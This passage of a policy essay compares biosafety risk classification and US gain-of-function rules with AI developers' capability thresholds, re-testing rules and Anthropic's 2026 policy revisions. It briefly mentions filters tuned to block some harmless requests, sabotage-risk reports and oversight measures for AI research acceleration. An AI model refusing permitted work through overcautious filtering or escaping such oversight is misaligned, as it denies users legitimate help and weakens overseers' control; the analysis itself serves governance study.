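Even if people agreed on the wording, they could still interpret it differently. The Belgian experts started from a single set of legal definitions and still needed a meeting and an explanatory note. An AI floor would need something similar, perhaps a set of worked cases. These might show, for instance, that saving an expert team a week on a literature review does not count as significant help, but solving a production problem that had stopped the team does. Writing the cases before testing the next model would make it harder to choose a convenient interpretation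 afterwards.

A common definition could also spread a mistake. If every developer had adopted Anthropic's April wording, all would have had the same problem, with no other definition to compare it against. Tian and Zheng could spot an oddity in the classification of eastern equine encephalitis virus because three authorities had classified it separately and reached three different answers.

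## Modified microbes and modified models: classifying by name or by property

Even if every authority agreed on a virus's risk group, that rating would apply only to the virus they had classified. Research can change a microbe without changing its name. If a laboratory worked with a drug-resistant version of a Group 2 virus, an inspector who looked the virus up would still find it listed in Group 2. A list can also overrate a microbe, because a weakened vaccine strain often shares a name with the dangerous virus it came from.

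### Stronger and weaker strains

Under NIH's 1996 rules, the parent strain's risk group is only a starting point. Investigators should consider higher containment for any strain known to be more hazardous than its parent. They may be able to use lower containment for certain weakened strains and for strains shown to have irreversibly lost the features that let them cause disease.

Vaccine strains are the clearest examples. NIH's list puts the wild viruses that cause yellow fever and Venezuelan equine encephalitis in Group 3 but a vaccine strain of each in Group 2. The word "irreversibly" matters because some weakened microbes become dangerous again. The live virus in the oral polio vaccine occasionally regains the ability to paralyze people as it spreads through a poorly vaccinated population.

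Nobody knows whether an untested strain is more hazardous than its parent, so the rule for stronger strains would, on its own, leave it at the parent's level. NIH partly closed this gap by asking investigators to seriously consider adding at least one level of containment if an experiment was likely to make a viral vector more harmful or let it infect new hosts. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page now has a draft replacement for these rules, published in August 2026.

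### From named agents to dangerous properties

Containment rules specify how a laboratory should do an experiment safely. In 2011, scientists announced that they had made a bird flu virus that could pass between mammals, and the resulting controversy led the US government to ask whether it should fund some experiments at all. Yandell describes in *Regulating Dangerous Research* how researchers in the field voluntarily stopped work while the government wrote new policies.

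These policies covered "dual-use" research, which could help people do harm as well as good. Over the next 14 years the government moved from naming microbes to describing dangerous results.

| Year | Policy | Research it singled out |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Dual-use policy for federal agencies | Seven kinds of experiment with any of 15 named agents and toxins |
| 2014 | Companion policy for universities and other institutions | The same |
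| 2017 | Framework for potential pandemic pathogens, known as P3CO | Work reasonably expected to create, transfer or use a potential pandemic pathogen with increased virulence or transmissibility |
| 2024 | One policy in place of the earlier three | Category 1: certain experiments with a longer list of agents. Category 2: work that could enhance a pathogen's pandemic potential |
| 2026 | Policy for stopping high-risk research | Work with any biological agent that could lead to one of seven outcomes and to serious harm to society |

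The 2012 policy applied only to listed experiments on listed microbes. The 2017 framework had no list of microbes, but funding agencies rarely used it. *Research Reviews*, from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, records only four projects that went through the special review. Reviewers accepted two with changes and rejected the relevant parts of the other two. So few referrals could mean that dangerous proposals were rare or that agencies failed to recognize them. Critics complained that agencies made these decisions largely in secret.

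COVID-19 exposed a problem with relying on fatality rate, as the 2017 framework did. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) report that government advisers wanted reviews to cover more than pathogens with a high fatality rate, because COVID-19 kills a small share of the people it infects but spreads so easily that it killed millions. Boston University's rules for applying the 2024 policy define the pathogens covered as those that can probably spread uncontrollably and cause "moderate to severe disease" (Boston University, 2024).

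The 2024 policy brought more studies under review but was narrower than an earlier proposal, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter rules, gave it an A minus and told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was much clearer than the old guidance in many ways. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a replacement. NIH then suspended or ended funding for projects that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a microbe new and more harmful abilities.

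### The 2026 policy

The U.S. Government published the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), in July 2026. Its definition of dangerous gain-of-function research has two parts, and a project must meet both to qualify.

First, the research must seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

1. greater harm from the agent, including through the creation of "mirror" organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules
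2. weaker immunity to the agent, or a less effective vaccine
3. resistance to useful treatments, or an ability to evade detection
4. greater stability or easier spread
5. a change in which hosts or tissues it infects
6. a more susceptible human, animal or plant population
7. the return of an eradicated or extinct agent

Second, the research must be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences". Examples include trade losses in an important farm product and a surge of patients that impairs the health system.

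The seven outcomes closely follow the seven kinds of experiment in the 2012 policy. The main change is that they now apply to any biological agent, not just the 15 on a list.

Federal agencies may not fund research that meets this definition. They may fund "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which could possibly lead to one of the outcomes, but only after an independent review. The process works like this:

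- Before applying for money, the lead researcher decides whether the project falls into either category and attests to the answer in writing. The institution makes its own attestation.
- If the project might qualify, the researcher and an institutional committee analyze its risks and benefits. If an agency is considering funding it, they also write a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research.
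- A single national review board, made up of officials and experts with no conflicts of interest, makes a recommendation, ideally within 90 days. The funding agency then decides.

After the award, researchers must keep checking their work against the definition. If it may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. The board may also audit up to a quarter of the attestations that a project raises no concern.

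The policy gave agencies 90 days to set up the board. According to ASPR, a federally funded research center will run it to keep it independent. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) required projects already flagged as potentially dangerous to stay paused until the new system was ready.

### Is the definition too broad?

Many infectious disease researchers object to the new U.S. ban on dangerous pathogen research. In ASM (2026), the American Society for Microbiology objects that the definitions are broad, the penalties high, and the line between "dangerous" and "potentially dangerous" work ambiguous. The society expects the ban to make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the policy seemed intended to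 discourage all kinds of infectious disease research.

Lipsitch's reaction is more telling because he favors strict regulation. He thought agencies could apply the policy anywhere from too permissively to too restrictively. Under the same wording, one agency could therefore approve a dangerous project while another blocked a harmless one.

The projects that NIH paused in 2025 give the critics some support. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, counts 40, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some involved antibodies and had no direct connection with a pathogen. The pauses show how far cautious officials can stretch a broad definition. The new policy keeps much of the 2025 order's wording, but NIH paused these projects before there was a board to review them, so the pauses are not evidence of how the board will decide.

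The government answers that the policy targets consequences and allows useful medical research. HHS, the US health department, says that work on vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests can continue under safeguards. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* page describes the policy as one clear standard in place of several "complex and subjective" ones, and says the policy is not intended to impede basic or applied research. The policy allows officials to weigh a project's contribution to new medicines against its possible harm.

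The government is right that a list of names would miss a dangerous version of an unlisted microbe, but its claim that the new standard is clear is harder to accept. Much ordinary research involves one of the seven outcomes. Scientists study drug resistance, for example, to keep drugs working. The requirement of serious harm to society therefore has to separate routine projects from dangerous ones, and it is the part of the standard that takes the most judgment to apply. A researcher studying resistance in tuberculosis could reasonably argue that a slow, treatable disease would not overwhelm hospitals, and a cautious university lawyer could equally reasonably reply that resistant tuberculosis is much harder to treat.

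Worked examples would help here, as they would with AI thresholds. The board must already report publicly every year on its recommendations, and it could include short accounts of projects it considered routine, potentially dangerous or prohibited.

### The Boston University dispute

In October 2022 researchers at Boston University reported an experiment with a hybrid of two coronavirus strains, Omicron and a strain from early in the pandemic. They wanted to know whether Omicron usually caused milder disease because of its spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. They tested the hybrid in mice that were especially vulnerable to the virus.

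| Strain | Deaths among infected mice |
|---|---|
| Early pandemic strain | 6 of 6 |
| Hybrid | 8 of 10 |
| Omicron | None |

A British newspaper announced a deadly new Covid strain. The university behind the work replied that it was not gain-of-function research, because the strain, a hybrid of Omicron and an early strain, was less dangerous than the early one. But as the virologist David Ho pointed out in Scientific American's *Which COVID Studies Pose a Biohazard?*, the hybrid was more harmful than Omicron and could evade many antibodies, as Omicron did. Whether the work counted as gain-of-function research therefore depended on which parent the hybrid was compared with, and nobody had settled that.

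Even the university's preferred comparison was poor evidence that the hybrid was less lethal than the early strain. If both were equally lethal, and two of the 16 mice were going to survive anyway, there was a 37.5% chance that both survivors would be in the hybrid group. In Boston University's *NEIDL Researchers Refute UK Article about COVID Strain*, the director of the laboratory, Ronald Corley, said that the early strain kills 80% to 100% of such mice, a range that includes the hybrid's 80%. The results also gave no sign that the hybrid was more lethal.

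The results also came too late to decide whether the rule applied, because the 2017 framework depended on what scientists could "reasonably anticipate" before they started. The team was testing whether the spike protein made Omicron mild. Scientists who thought it did would have predicted a mild hybrid, while those who doubted it would have predicted something closer to the early strain.

Experts disagreed about the experiment. Emily Erbelding, an official at the NIH institute that funds infectious disease research, said the team should have described the work in advance and that the institute would probably have convened a committee to assess it, according to CIDRAP's *Lab-made SARS-CoV-2 study prompts gain-of-function questions*. Syra Madad, who was a member of the government's biosecurity advisory board, also thought the experiment met the criteria for review. The virologist Jesse Bloom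 thought the risk was fairly low, because newer variants had already outcompeted both parent strains and the hybrid would probably not have spread far.

The government was not consistent either. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had done a similar study, but the agency decided it fell outside the framework because it aimed to understand the virus, not make it more potent. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, disagreed. He argued that because good intentions do not make a pathogen less dangerous, a study needs review whenever researchers can foresee that it might produce a more harmful strain.

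Boston University also argued that the framework applied only to federally funded research and that the university had paid for this experiment itself. The paper acknowledged five NIH grants. In The Brink's *BU Responds to NIH Funding Clarification Request after False Stories*, the university said that two had paid for equipment and that its researchers had cited the other three by mistake.

Under the 2026 policy, the funding argument would no longer exempt such a study from screening. Institutions that receive federal life sciences money must now check all their life sciences research, whoever funds it, against the definitions and report potentially dangerous projects every year. The comparison problem remains, because the policy refers to enhancing the harm from "the biological agent", and it is still unclear which parent of a hybrid that means.

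Two virologists at a Texas laboratory who wanted to do nearly identical experiments avoided most of this trouble by asking their NIH funder first. The funder and the local biosafety committee agreed, on condition that the researchers stop and report quickly if the changes made the virus significantly more harmful to animals or better at multiplying in cells. Nobody had to predict the result correctly, because they had already agreed what to do if it was bad.

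Gillum and Vogel (2022) note that institutions interpret federal policy on their own, with no standard procedure for internal biosafety reviews. Vague rules can also suppress useful results. Ho's laboratory found coronavirus mutations that helped the virus evade antibody drugs, and some of those mutations later appeared in Omicron's descendants. Ho scaled back the work and did not publish it, out of concern about how officials would react.

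### How an AI model changes after testing

A developer tests a model, announces which capability thresholds it has reached, and then often keeps changing it under the same name. The closest equivalent to modifying a strain is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples and can give a model new skills by altering its weights. A developer can also leave the weights alone and connect the model to new tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, or give it more computing time to reason for longer or make more attempts.

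More attempts can matter a great deal. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds 5% of the time would look unimpressive in a test that allowed one attempt. With 50 attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. This helps an attacker only if they can tell which attempt worked. Someone breaking into a computer usually finds out at once whether an attempt worked, but someone following biological advice might need weeks in a laboratory to check each answer. A cyber test therefore goes out of date faster than a biological one when computing gets cheaper.

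Developers sometimes weaken a model deliberately, for example by removing knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. NIH's test for weakened strains is worth applying here. The developer would have to show that the ability was irreversibly gone, not just that the model did badly on an exam. Few models with published weights would pass, since other people can retrain them. Scientists did this within weeks to the genetic model whose developers had left certain viruses out of its training data. A developer that keeps the weights and controls all further training has a better case for lighter safeguards.

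The 2026 biology policy covers plans to create or modify a biological agent based on computer research, but it mostly excludes purely computational work, so it does not settle these questions for AI. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that a government group will instead monitor developments in AI and biology.

### When companies test again

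AI companies have moved away from fixed rules for re-testing, much as the US government moved away from lists. Their early rules relied on "effective compute", which is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods.

| Company | Early rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools | 2026 (version 3.0): publish a risk report every three to six months, and explain how a significantly more capable new model affects it |
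| Google DeepMind | 2024: aim to test after every sixfold increase, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress | 2025: assess later versions of a model again if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better |
| OpenAI | 2023: test after every twofold increase during training | 2025: reassess an existing model when a significant change, such as allowing fine-tuning, releasing weights or adding major features, makes the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable |

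OpenAI's current rule is the closest to the biological policies because it lists events that can make an earlier test result misleading. Suppose a company tests a model every six months. If it tests the model in January and gives it the ability to run code in February, customers would use the more capable version for five months before the next test in July. OpenAI's rule could require a new assessment in February.

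Like the thresholds, these rules depend on vague words such as "significant". OpenAI's framework also covers small updates that bring "unexpectedly significant" increases in capability, but the company can discover an unexpected increase only by testing. NIH's rule about strains "known" to be more hazardous has the same problem. It would help to run a short automatic test after every update and reserve the full, expensive set of tests for updates that produce a large change.

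Developers also need to choose the right baseline, as the Boston case shows. Suppose a company runs its full tests whenever a model scores at least five percentage points higher than the previous version. Ten updates that each add three points would raise the score by 30 points without triggering a full test. If the company instead compared each update with the last version it had fully tested, it would run the full tests after the second update.

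The Texas agreement is a useful template for writing this down. Before an update, the developer would record which version it is comparing against, how large an increase matters, and what it will do if it finds one, such as delaying the update until it has completed the full tests. This would work for the developer's own changes, but customers can connect the model to tools the developer has never seen. The full tests should therefore use the strongest tools and the largest computing budget that a determined customer could plausibly supply.

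## Provisional classification and later revision

Laboratories often have to handle a new virus before anyone knows how dangerous it is. They can classify it provisionally, placing it in a stricter class because nobody can yet rule out serious harm. AI developers do the same with some new models. Provisional classifications are meant to be temporary, but the people who end them usually save money by doing so. Outsiders therefore need a way to check whether a revision is justified.

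### A test for revisions

It helps to ask what changed. The evidence about the hazard may have changed, as when an experiment shows that a virus can't infect people. The surrounding conditions may have changed, because a vaccine arrived or most people became immune. Or perhaps only the cost of compliance changed, and the danger is the same.

The expected-cost comparison from the discussion of misclassification shows why the difference matters. Suppose a committee thinks there is a 20% chance that a new microbe is dangerous. Protecting too little against a dangerous microbe would cause 50 units of harm, and protecting too much against a harmless one would waste 4.

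| Situation | Chance of danger | Harm if underprotected | Cost of needless precautions | Expected harm in the lower class | Expected waste in the stricter class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 50 | 4 | 10 | 3.2 |
| An experiment is reassuring | 3% | 50 | 4 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| A treatment arrives | 20% | 10 | 4 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Precautions become more expensive | 20% | 50 | 16 | 10 | 12.8 |

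The committee should start with the stricter class. Any one of the later changes would give the lower class a lower combined total of expected harm and spending on precautions. After the experiment or the treatment, the expected harm in the lower class falls from 10 to 2 or less, but it stays at 10 if only the price of precautions rises.

A committee may be right to relax a rule because of its cost. But it should give that reason instead of announcing that the microbe is safe, since the laboratory saves the money and other people may suffer the harm. The reason also determines what should reverse the decision. A microbe moved to a lower class because of a vaccine should move back up if the vaccine stops working.

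### Recombinant DNA: a danger nobody had observed

In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists to postpone some recombinant DNA experiments. They worried, for example, that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumor virus might spread cancer, though no such thing had happened. After a conference at Asilomar, California, in 1975, NIH wrote its 1976 guidelines to deal with this conjectured danger.

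The guidelines combined the four grades of physical containment, P1 to P4, with biological containment, which meant growing the DNA in bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Under the middle grade of biological containment, no more than one bacterium in 100 million could preserve the new DNA in ordinary conditions. The rules were stricter for DNA from species more closely related to humans. Cloning random fragments of DNA from most mammals required P3, while using primate DNA required P4 unless researchers had an even weaker bacterium. Viruses hidden in primate DNA were thought more likely to infect people. NIH also banned some experiments, such as cloning the gene for botulinum toxin.

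Most of this work used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had grown since the 1920s, so the risk depended largely on whether K-12 could cause an outbreak. Infectious disease specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 to review the evidence. Volunteers had swallowed billions of the bacteria and stopped shedding them within days. Other researchers had given K-12 genes from disease-causing bacteria without producing an effective pathogen. The chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, reported unanimous agreement that added DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. Biologists also discovered that year that many animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria can't remove, so a random piece of animal DNA would rarely produce a working protein in K-12.

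NIH also ran a direct test. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put the genome of polyoma, a virus that causes tumors in mice, into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice in a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick. Polyoma suited the test because a tiny amount of it infects a mouse. Mice that swallowed the bacteria did not become infected. Some mice injected with material carrying two joined copies of the genome did, though this material was far less infectious than polyoma itself. Critics thought these infections deserved more attention than they got.

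In December 1978 NIH lowered most containment levels and exempted some experiments entirely. In January 1980 it moved most K-12 work to P1. Its advisers later considered making the guidelines voluntary and decided against it, but NIH lifted its outright bans in 1982.

Compliance had become more burdensome over the same years. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to use a P4 laboratory at Porton Down, a military site in England, and then found that it had cloned rat insulin by mistake. A rival group avoided the restriction by building the gene chemically. Universities and the new biotechnology companies had obvious reasons to want looser rules. The revision still passes the test for K-12, because the experiments lowered the estimated danger regardless of how burdensome containment was. There was less evidence for other host organisms.

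### SARS-CoV-2: immunity and treatments

In May 2020 CDC issued interim guidance that called for BSL-3. NIH's *Biosafety Considerations for Research Involving SARS-CoV-2* explains that CDC cited the outbreak, the virus's unknown properties and the data available at the time as its reasons. NIH then told biosafety committees to treat the virus as Risk Group 3 when they began a risk assessment.

On December 20, 2024, NIH moved SARS-CoV-2 to Risk Group 2, and CDC withdrew its BSL-3 guidance and recommended BSL-2 as a minimum, according to Virginia Tech's *Updated Guidance Regarding Risk Group of SARS-CoV-2* (2025). A working group from several agencies had reviewed new information about the virus, population immunity and the available medical countermeasures.

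Two of those three considerations concern conditions outside the laboratory rather than the virus itself. In 2020 an infected laboratory worker could have started a chain of infections among people with no protection. By 2024 most people had some immunity, and the worker was probably more likely to catch the virus on the way to work. The virus's place in a lower risk group therefore depends on that immunity lasting. NIH still asks committees to consider whether an experiment uses a new, uncharacterized variant or a hybrid virus, and committees can require containment above BSL-2.

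Some universities kept extra precautions after the national downgrade. UCLA (2025) adopted "BSL-2+" for work with the live virus, which required respirators, two pairs of gloves and a room closed to anyone not involved. It said its committee might still require BSL-3 for high-risk or emerging strains. Patient samples stayed at BSL-2. Laboratories with existing approvals had to keep their old containment until the committee approved a change.

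The episode also shows weaknesses in how NIH revises interim rules and how it classifies new coronaviruses. Vaccines were in use by the end of 2020, four years before the downgrade, and NIH mentions no review date or condition that would have ended the interim rule sooner. A yearly review would at least have required officials to explain why BSL-3 was still necessary. NIH lists the original SARS virus and the MERS virus by name in Group 3 and puts all other coronaviruses in Group 2, so a newly discovered coronavirus would start in Group 2 until somebody issued another interim rule.

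### Britain's three categories

The United Kingdom was the first European country to propose a classification of microbes, according to the Belgian Biosafety Server, a reference site. After several revisions between 1975 and 1978, the classification had three categories, A, B and C. The site calls this scheme "never very satisfactory". In 1984 an advisory committee replaced it with a system of four numbered groups, parallel to the American one.

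As far as this account shows, neither the microbes nor British medicine had changed. Officials replaced poor categories with better ones. WHO made a similar change in 2020 when it moved away from fixed levels. The test needs an extra step for such cases, because a new scheme can be a real improvement and also conceal a relaxation of requirements. According to the same site, political or economic considerations have sometimes been "overriding" when countries assigned microbes to groups.

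A published comparison of old and new classes would show whether a revision has relaxed the rules. When three categories become four, at least one has to split, and some microbes may gain or lose precautions. If six microbes move to stricter precautions and five to looser ones, the new scheme probably just sorts them better. But if twenty move to looser precautions and none to stricter ones, officials have relaxed the rules, even if they describe the change differently.

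### Precautionary activations in 2025

Anthropic's rules made provisional classification likely. According to its changelog, from October 2024 the company required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from its capability thresholds. A model would therefore get the stronger safeguards if testers could not make that case. The 1969 American list did the opposite, placing unlisted microbes in the lowest class by default.

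In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the biological weapons threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule this out. OpenAI took the same approach in July when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks for users. OpenAI treated the system as having High capability in biology, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

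These decisions were sensible because a missing filter could contribute to an attack, which is worse than frustrating some biology students with an unnecessary one. The precautions also gave both companies practice in running safeguards before they knew whether they needed them.

Scientists studied SARS-CoV-2 for more than four years before NIH settled the virus's risk group, but developers replaced the 2025 AI models within months and then had to assess their successors instead. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. That judgment about a later model can't show whether the precaution for Opus 4 had been necessary.

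The uncertainty now concerns Anthropic's higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. Anthropic judged with "some uncertainty" that the September model fell short of this threshold, and released the public version with the same biological safeguards as the previous model.

### Anthropic's policy in 2026

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appears in the table, helps oversee the company.

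| Version | Effective | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | February 24 | Rewrites the policy, separates the company's own plans from its advice to the industry, and drops cyber attack as a category |
| 3.1 | April 2 | Clarifies that the AI research threshold concerns the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity |
| 3.2 | April 29 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust ask for outside review of risk reports and approve the reviewers |
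| 3.3 | May 26 | Rewords the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8 | Narrows the AI research threshold and requires the company to disclose redactions in its public risk reports |

Anthropic now uses the AI Safety Levels only as names for existing protections, such as ASL-3. For more capable future models, it describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make about risk. The larger change was to its commitments. In May 2025 Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 turned much of this into advice that the company says it can't promise to follow alone, since less careful competitors might continue. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", but it revised the commitment in anticipation, which reduced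 its obligations immediately.

New evidence does not explain the removal of cyber attack from the core dangers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found the omission odd but understood the argument that cyber attacks might not be catastrophic enough on their own. That argument may be right, but models' cyber capability was growing. By September, Anthropic was describing Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as its strongest released models for cyber work, and it set the public version's filters to block some harmless requests to widen the safety margin.

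Read literally, the earlier biological criterion already covered existing models. Version 3.3 replaced it with the current one, which is about standing in for scarce specialists. Anthropic kept its biological safeguards afterwards, so the rewording probably did little to reduce its burden.

The threshold for AI research has changed most often. In March 2025 Anthropic split it into two levels, one for models that could fully automate entry-level research and another for models that could dramatically accelerate progress. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the first level, but that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than the company liked. Instead of relying on that judgment alone, it published a report on the model's sabotage risk. Anthropic rewrote the policy two weeks later, and the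 current version has no threshold for entry-level research. Its sections on misaligned models and its regular risk reports cover some of the same issues.

Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. This could mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers had become twice as productive, and Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1. Version 3.4 addressed the harder case where ideas are running out and progress would have slowed to half its old pace, but AI tools keep it at the old pace. This does not meet the threshold, even though AI has doubled progress compared with what would otherwise have happened. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might well continue without speeding up, whereas the threshold was meant for the start of dramatic self-improvement. It admitted that the threshold had "proven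 difficult to operationalize".

### The November 2026 determination

Version 3.4 took effect a week before the July 15 cutoff for Anthropic's August risk report. In the public report, the company put the acceleration from AI below a factor of two, though SiliconANGLE quotes it as "less confident in this assessment" than before. Anthropic was even less confident in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate there was just below two, and that it thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

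Anthropic then changed its position within about two weeks, mostly in the prospectus for its planned share sale. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the successive filings.

| Date | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | Prospectus | Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| November 2 | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had missed an acceleration in the past |
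| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model has not met the threshold, though this is uncertain |
| November 10 | Second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold |

Anthropic based the determination on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows this because a doubling counts if the company either observes or expects it. The system card and the filing can both be right, since the�card covers a single model and the filing covers where the company's research is heading. In tests from September, METR (2026) had also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

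This is provisional classification on a larger scale. Acting on a forecast is the more cautious choice because measurements of speed lag behind the research. Anthropic had also begun preparing, and recorded in April that it had launched the ambitious security projects planned for this threshold.

Critics raised several objections. Four days before the filing, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold already appeared to have been crossed. Cotra had not seen the unredacted version of METR's November assessment, which found that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate. In a section heading of *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) accused the company of gaslighting its readers about automated research. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, and pointed out that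 the filing does not identify the future models, the expected acceleration or the date. Anthropic had redacted the forecasts for future models, along with other evidence, from METR's assessment.

The missing forecasts are the most serious problem. In 1976 NIH also acted on a conjecture, but the conjecture was public, so scientists could test it by feeding E. coli K-12 to mice. Nobody outside Anthropic and its reviewers can run an equivalent test here, either to confirm the determination or to justify lifting it later.

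Several of the policy's strictest duties apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that it concludes have crossed the AI research threshold. One is a full outside review when a risk report on such a model has significant redactions. If the company has met the threshold but none of its current models has, the policy leaves unclear whether these duties have begun. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30, as Eadicicco reported, but the policy did not clearly require it to.

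### Do thresholds move when models approach them?

The timing of Anthropic's revisions supports the charge that the company changes its rules when they become inconvenient. Eight days before it activated ASL-3 in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. It dropped the threshold for entry-level research soon after finding that it was hard to rule out. It changed the biological criterion after a model had met it as written. It changed the criterion for AI research a week before the cutoff for a report whose figures came out at almost exactly two.

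Anthropic's supporters can reply that the early wording was poor because it was a first attempt to describe abilities that nobody had seen. Some of the changes support this. Doubling researchers' productivity is different from doubling AI progress, and the old biological criterion was too broad to be useful. Anthropic also said it excluded insiders because it thought dangerous access was more likely to spread through a jailbreak that many people could use than through theft by one of the few employees able to steal a model.

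Not every change has loosened the policy. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programs, and in 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust a say over outside reviewers. In the November determination, the company accepted a threshold as met when it could have kept disputing it.

The direction of the changes is more revealing than their timing, which can't settle the argument on its own because people often discover that a criterion is badly worded only when something comes close to meeting it. When models came close to one of these thresholds, the revision raised the threshold, removed it or reduced the protection it required. If the early drafts had simply been imprecise, some should have turned out too lax, and Anthropic would have tightened them.

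Even AI developers acting in good faith are likely to correct overcautious thresholds first and leave dangerously lax ones in place. A threshold that is too strict forces them to act, so they notice the mistake, whereas one that is too lax has no visible effect until something goes wrong. Biosafety has the opposite bias, because infections draw attention to pathogens that were classified too low.

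Poor wording can explain why Anthropic needed to revise a threshold, but the company still chose the new wording and applied it immediately. A comparison like the one suggested for Britain's categories would help. For one reporting period, the developer would assess its models under both the old and new wording and publish both results. If the results differed, the old safeguards would stay in place until an outside reviewer agreed that the new wording described the danger better. This would add little burden when the revision was a real clarification, because the two results would usually match.

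### Intermediate warning levels

Some of these disputes arise because a threshold is a single line near the dangerous end of the scale. A developer needs evidence about the whole process of making a biological weapon to conclude that a model has crossed the line, but nobody can ethically test that process from start to finish. One doubtful step is enough for the developer to conclude that the model has not crossed it. Suppose the process has five steps, and evaluators are independently 90% sure that the model can help enough with each. They can be only 0.9⁵, or about 59%, sure about all five. If they require 90% confidence, they will report that the model has not crossed the threshold, even though they think it probably has.

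Warning levels could instead depend on partial results that a developer can measure. One might apply when a model halves the time a novice needs for a harmless laboratory task, and a higher one when the novice no longer needs an expert to correct mistakes. Each would trigger some safeguards before the model reaches the final threshold. Laboratories use BSL-2+ in a similar way, for work that needs more containment than BSL-2 but doesn't justify a BSL-3 building.

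The case is stronger for AI research, where a factor of two is an enormous change. In Anthropic's example, doubled progress means an 81-fold gain in a year. If computing power only triples as usual, efficiency has to improve by a factor of 27 instead of its normal 3, which equals three years of normal gains (3 × 3 × 3) in one year.

Cotra adds that researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so speeding up their work does not speed up discovery by the same amount. If labor and computing power matter equally, discovery speeds up only by the square root of the increase in labor, so tripling its pace requires nine times as much effective labor. Cotra's own range is four to nine times at first, rising to perhaps ten as easy ideas run out. The model is very simple, but it suggests that a company would already be working in a radically different way by the time it crossed the threshold.

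Levels such as 1.25 and 1.5 times the normal pace would give earlier notice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's assessment. Later estimates were about 1.7 and then 1.9. With a level at 1.5, some safeguards would have been due by the end of September, and much less would have depended on whether the July figure was 1.97 or 2.

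Anthropic says in its current policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger less demanding versions of the safeguards for automated research, but it has not yet added any.

Mowshowitz puts the plausible range around METR's estimate of doubled progress at about 1.3 to 3, so evaluators still could not be confident which side of 1.5 the company was on. The early levels should therefore trigger measures that do little damage if the estimate is too high, such as more complete logs of AI agents' work, an outside review, or an early start on security that takes a year to build.

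## Enforcement: from advice to binding rules

An early warning level for AI research would do little good if a company could drop it when it became inconvenient. Biosafety has largely solved this problem in some places but not in others. One American laboratory may follow BSL-3 because a manual recommends it, while another must follow it to keep its grants. In Europe, the equivalent level is part of workplace safety law.

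### Five rules with different legal force

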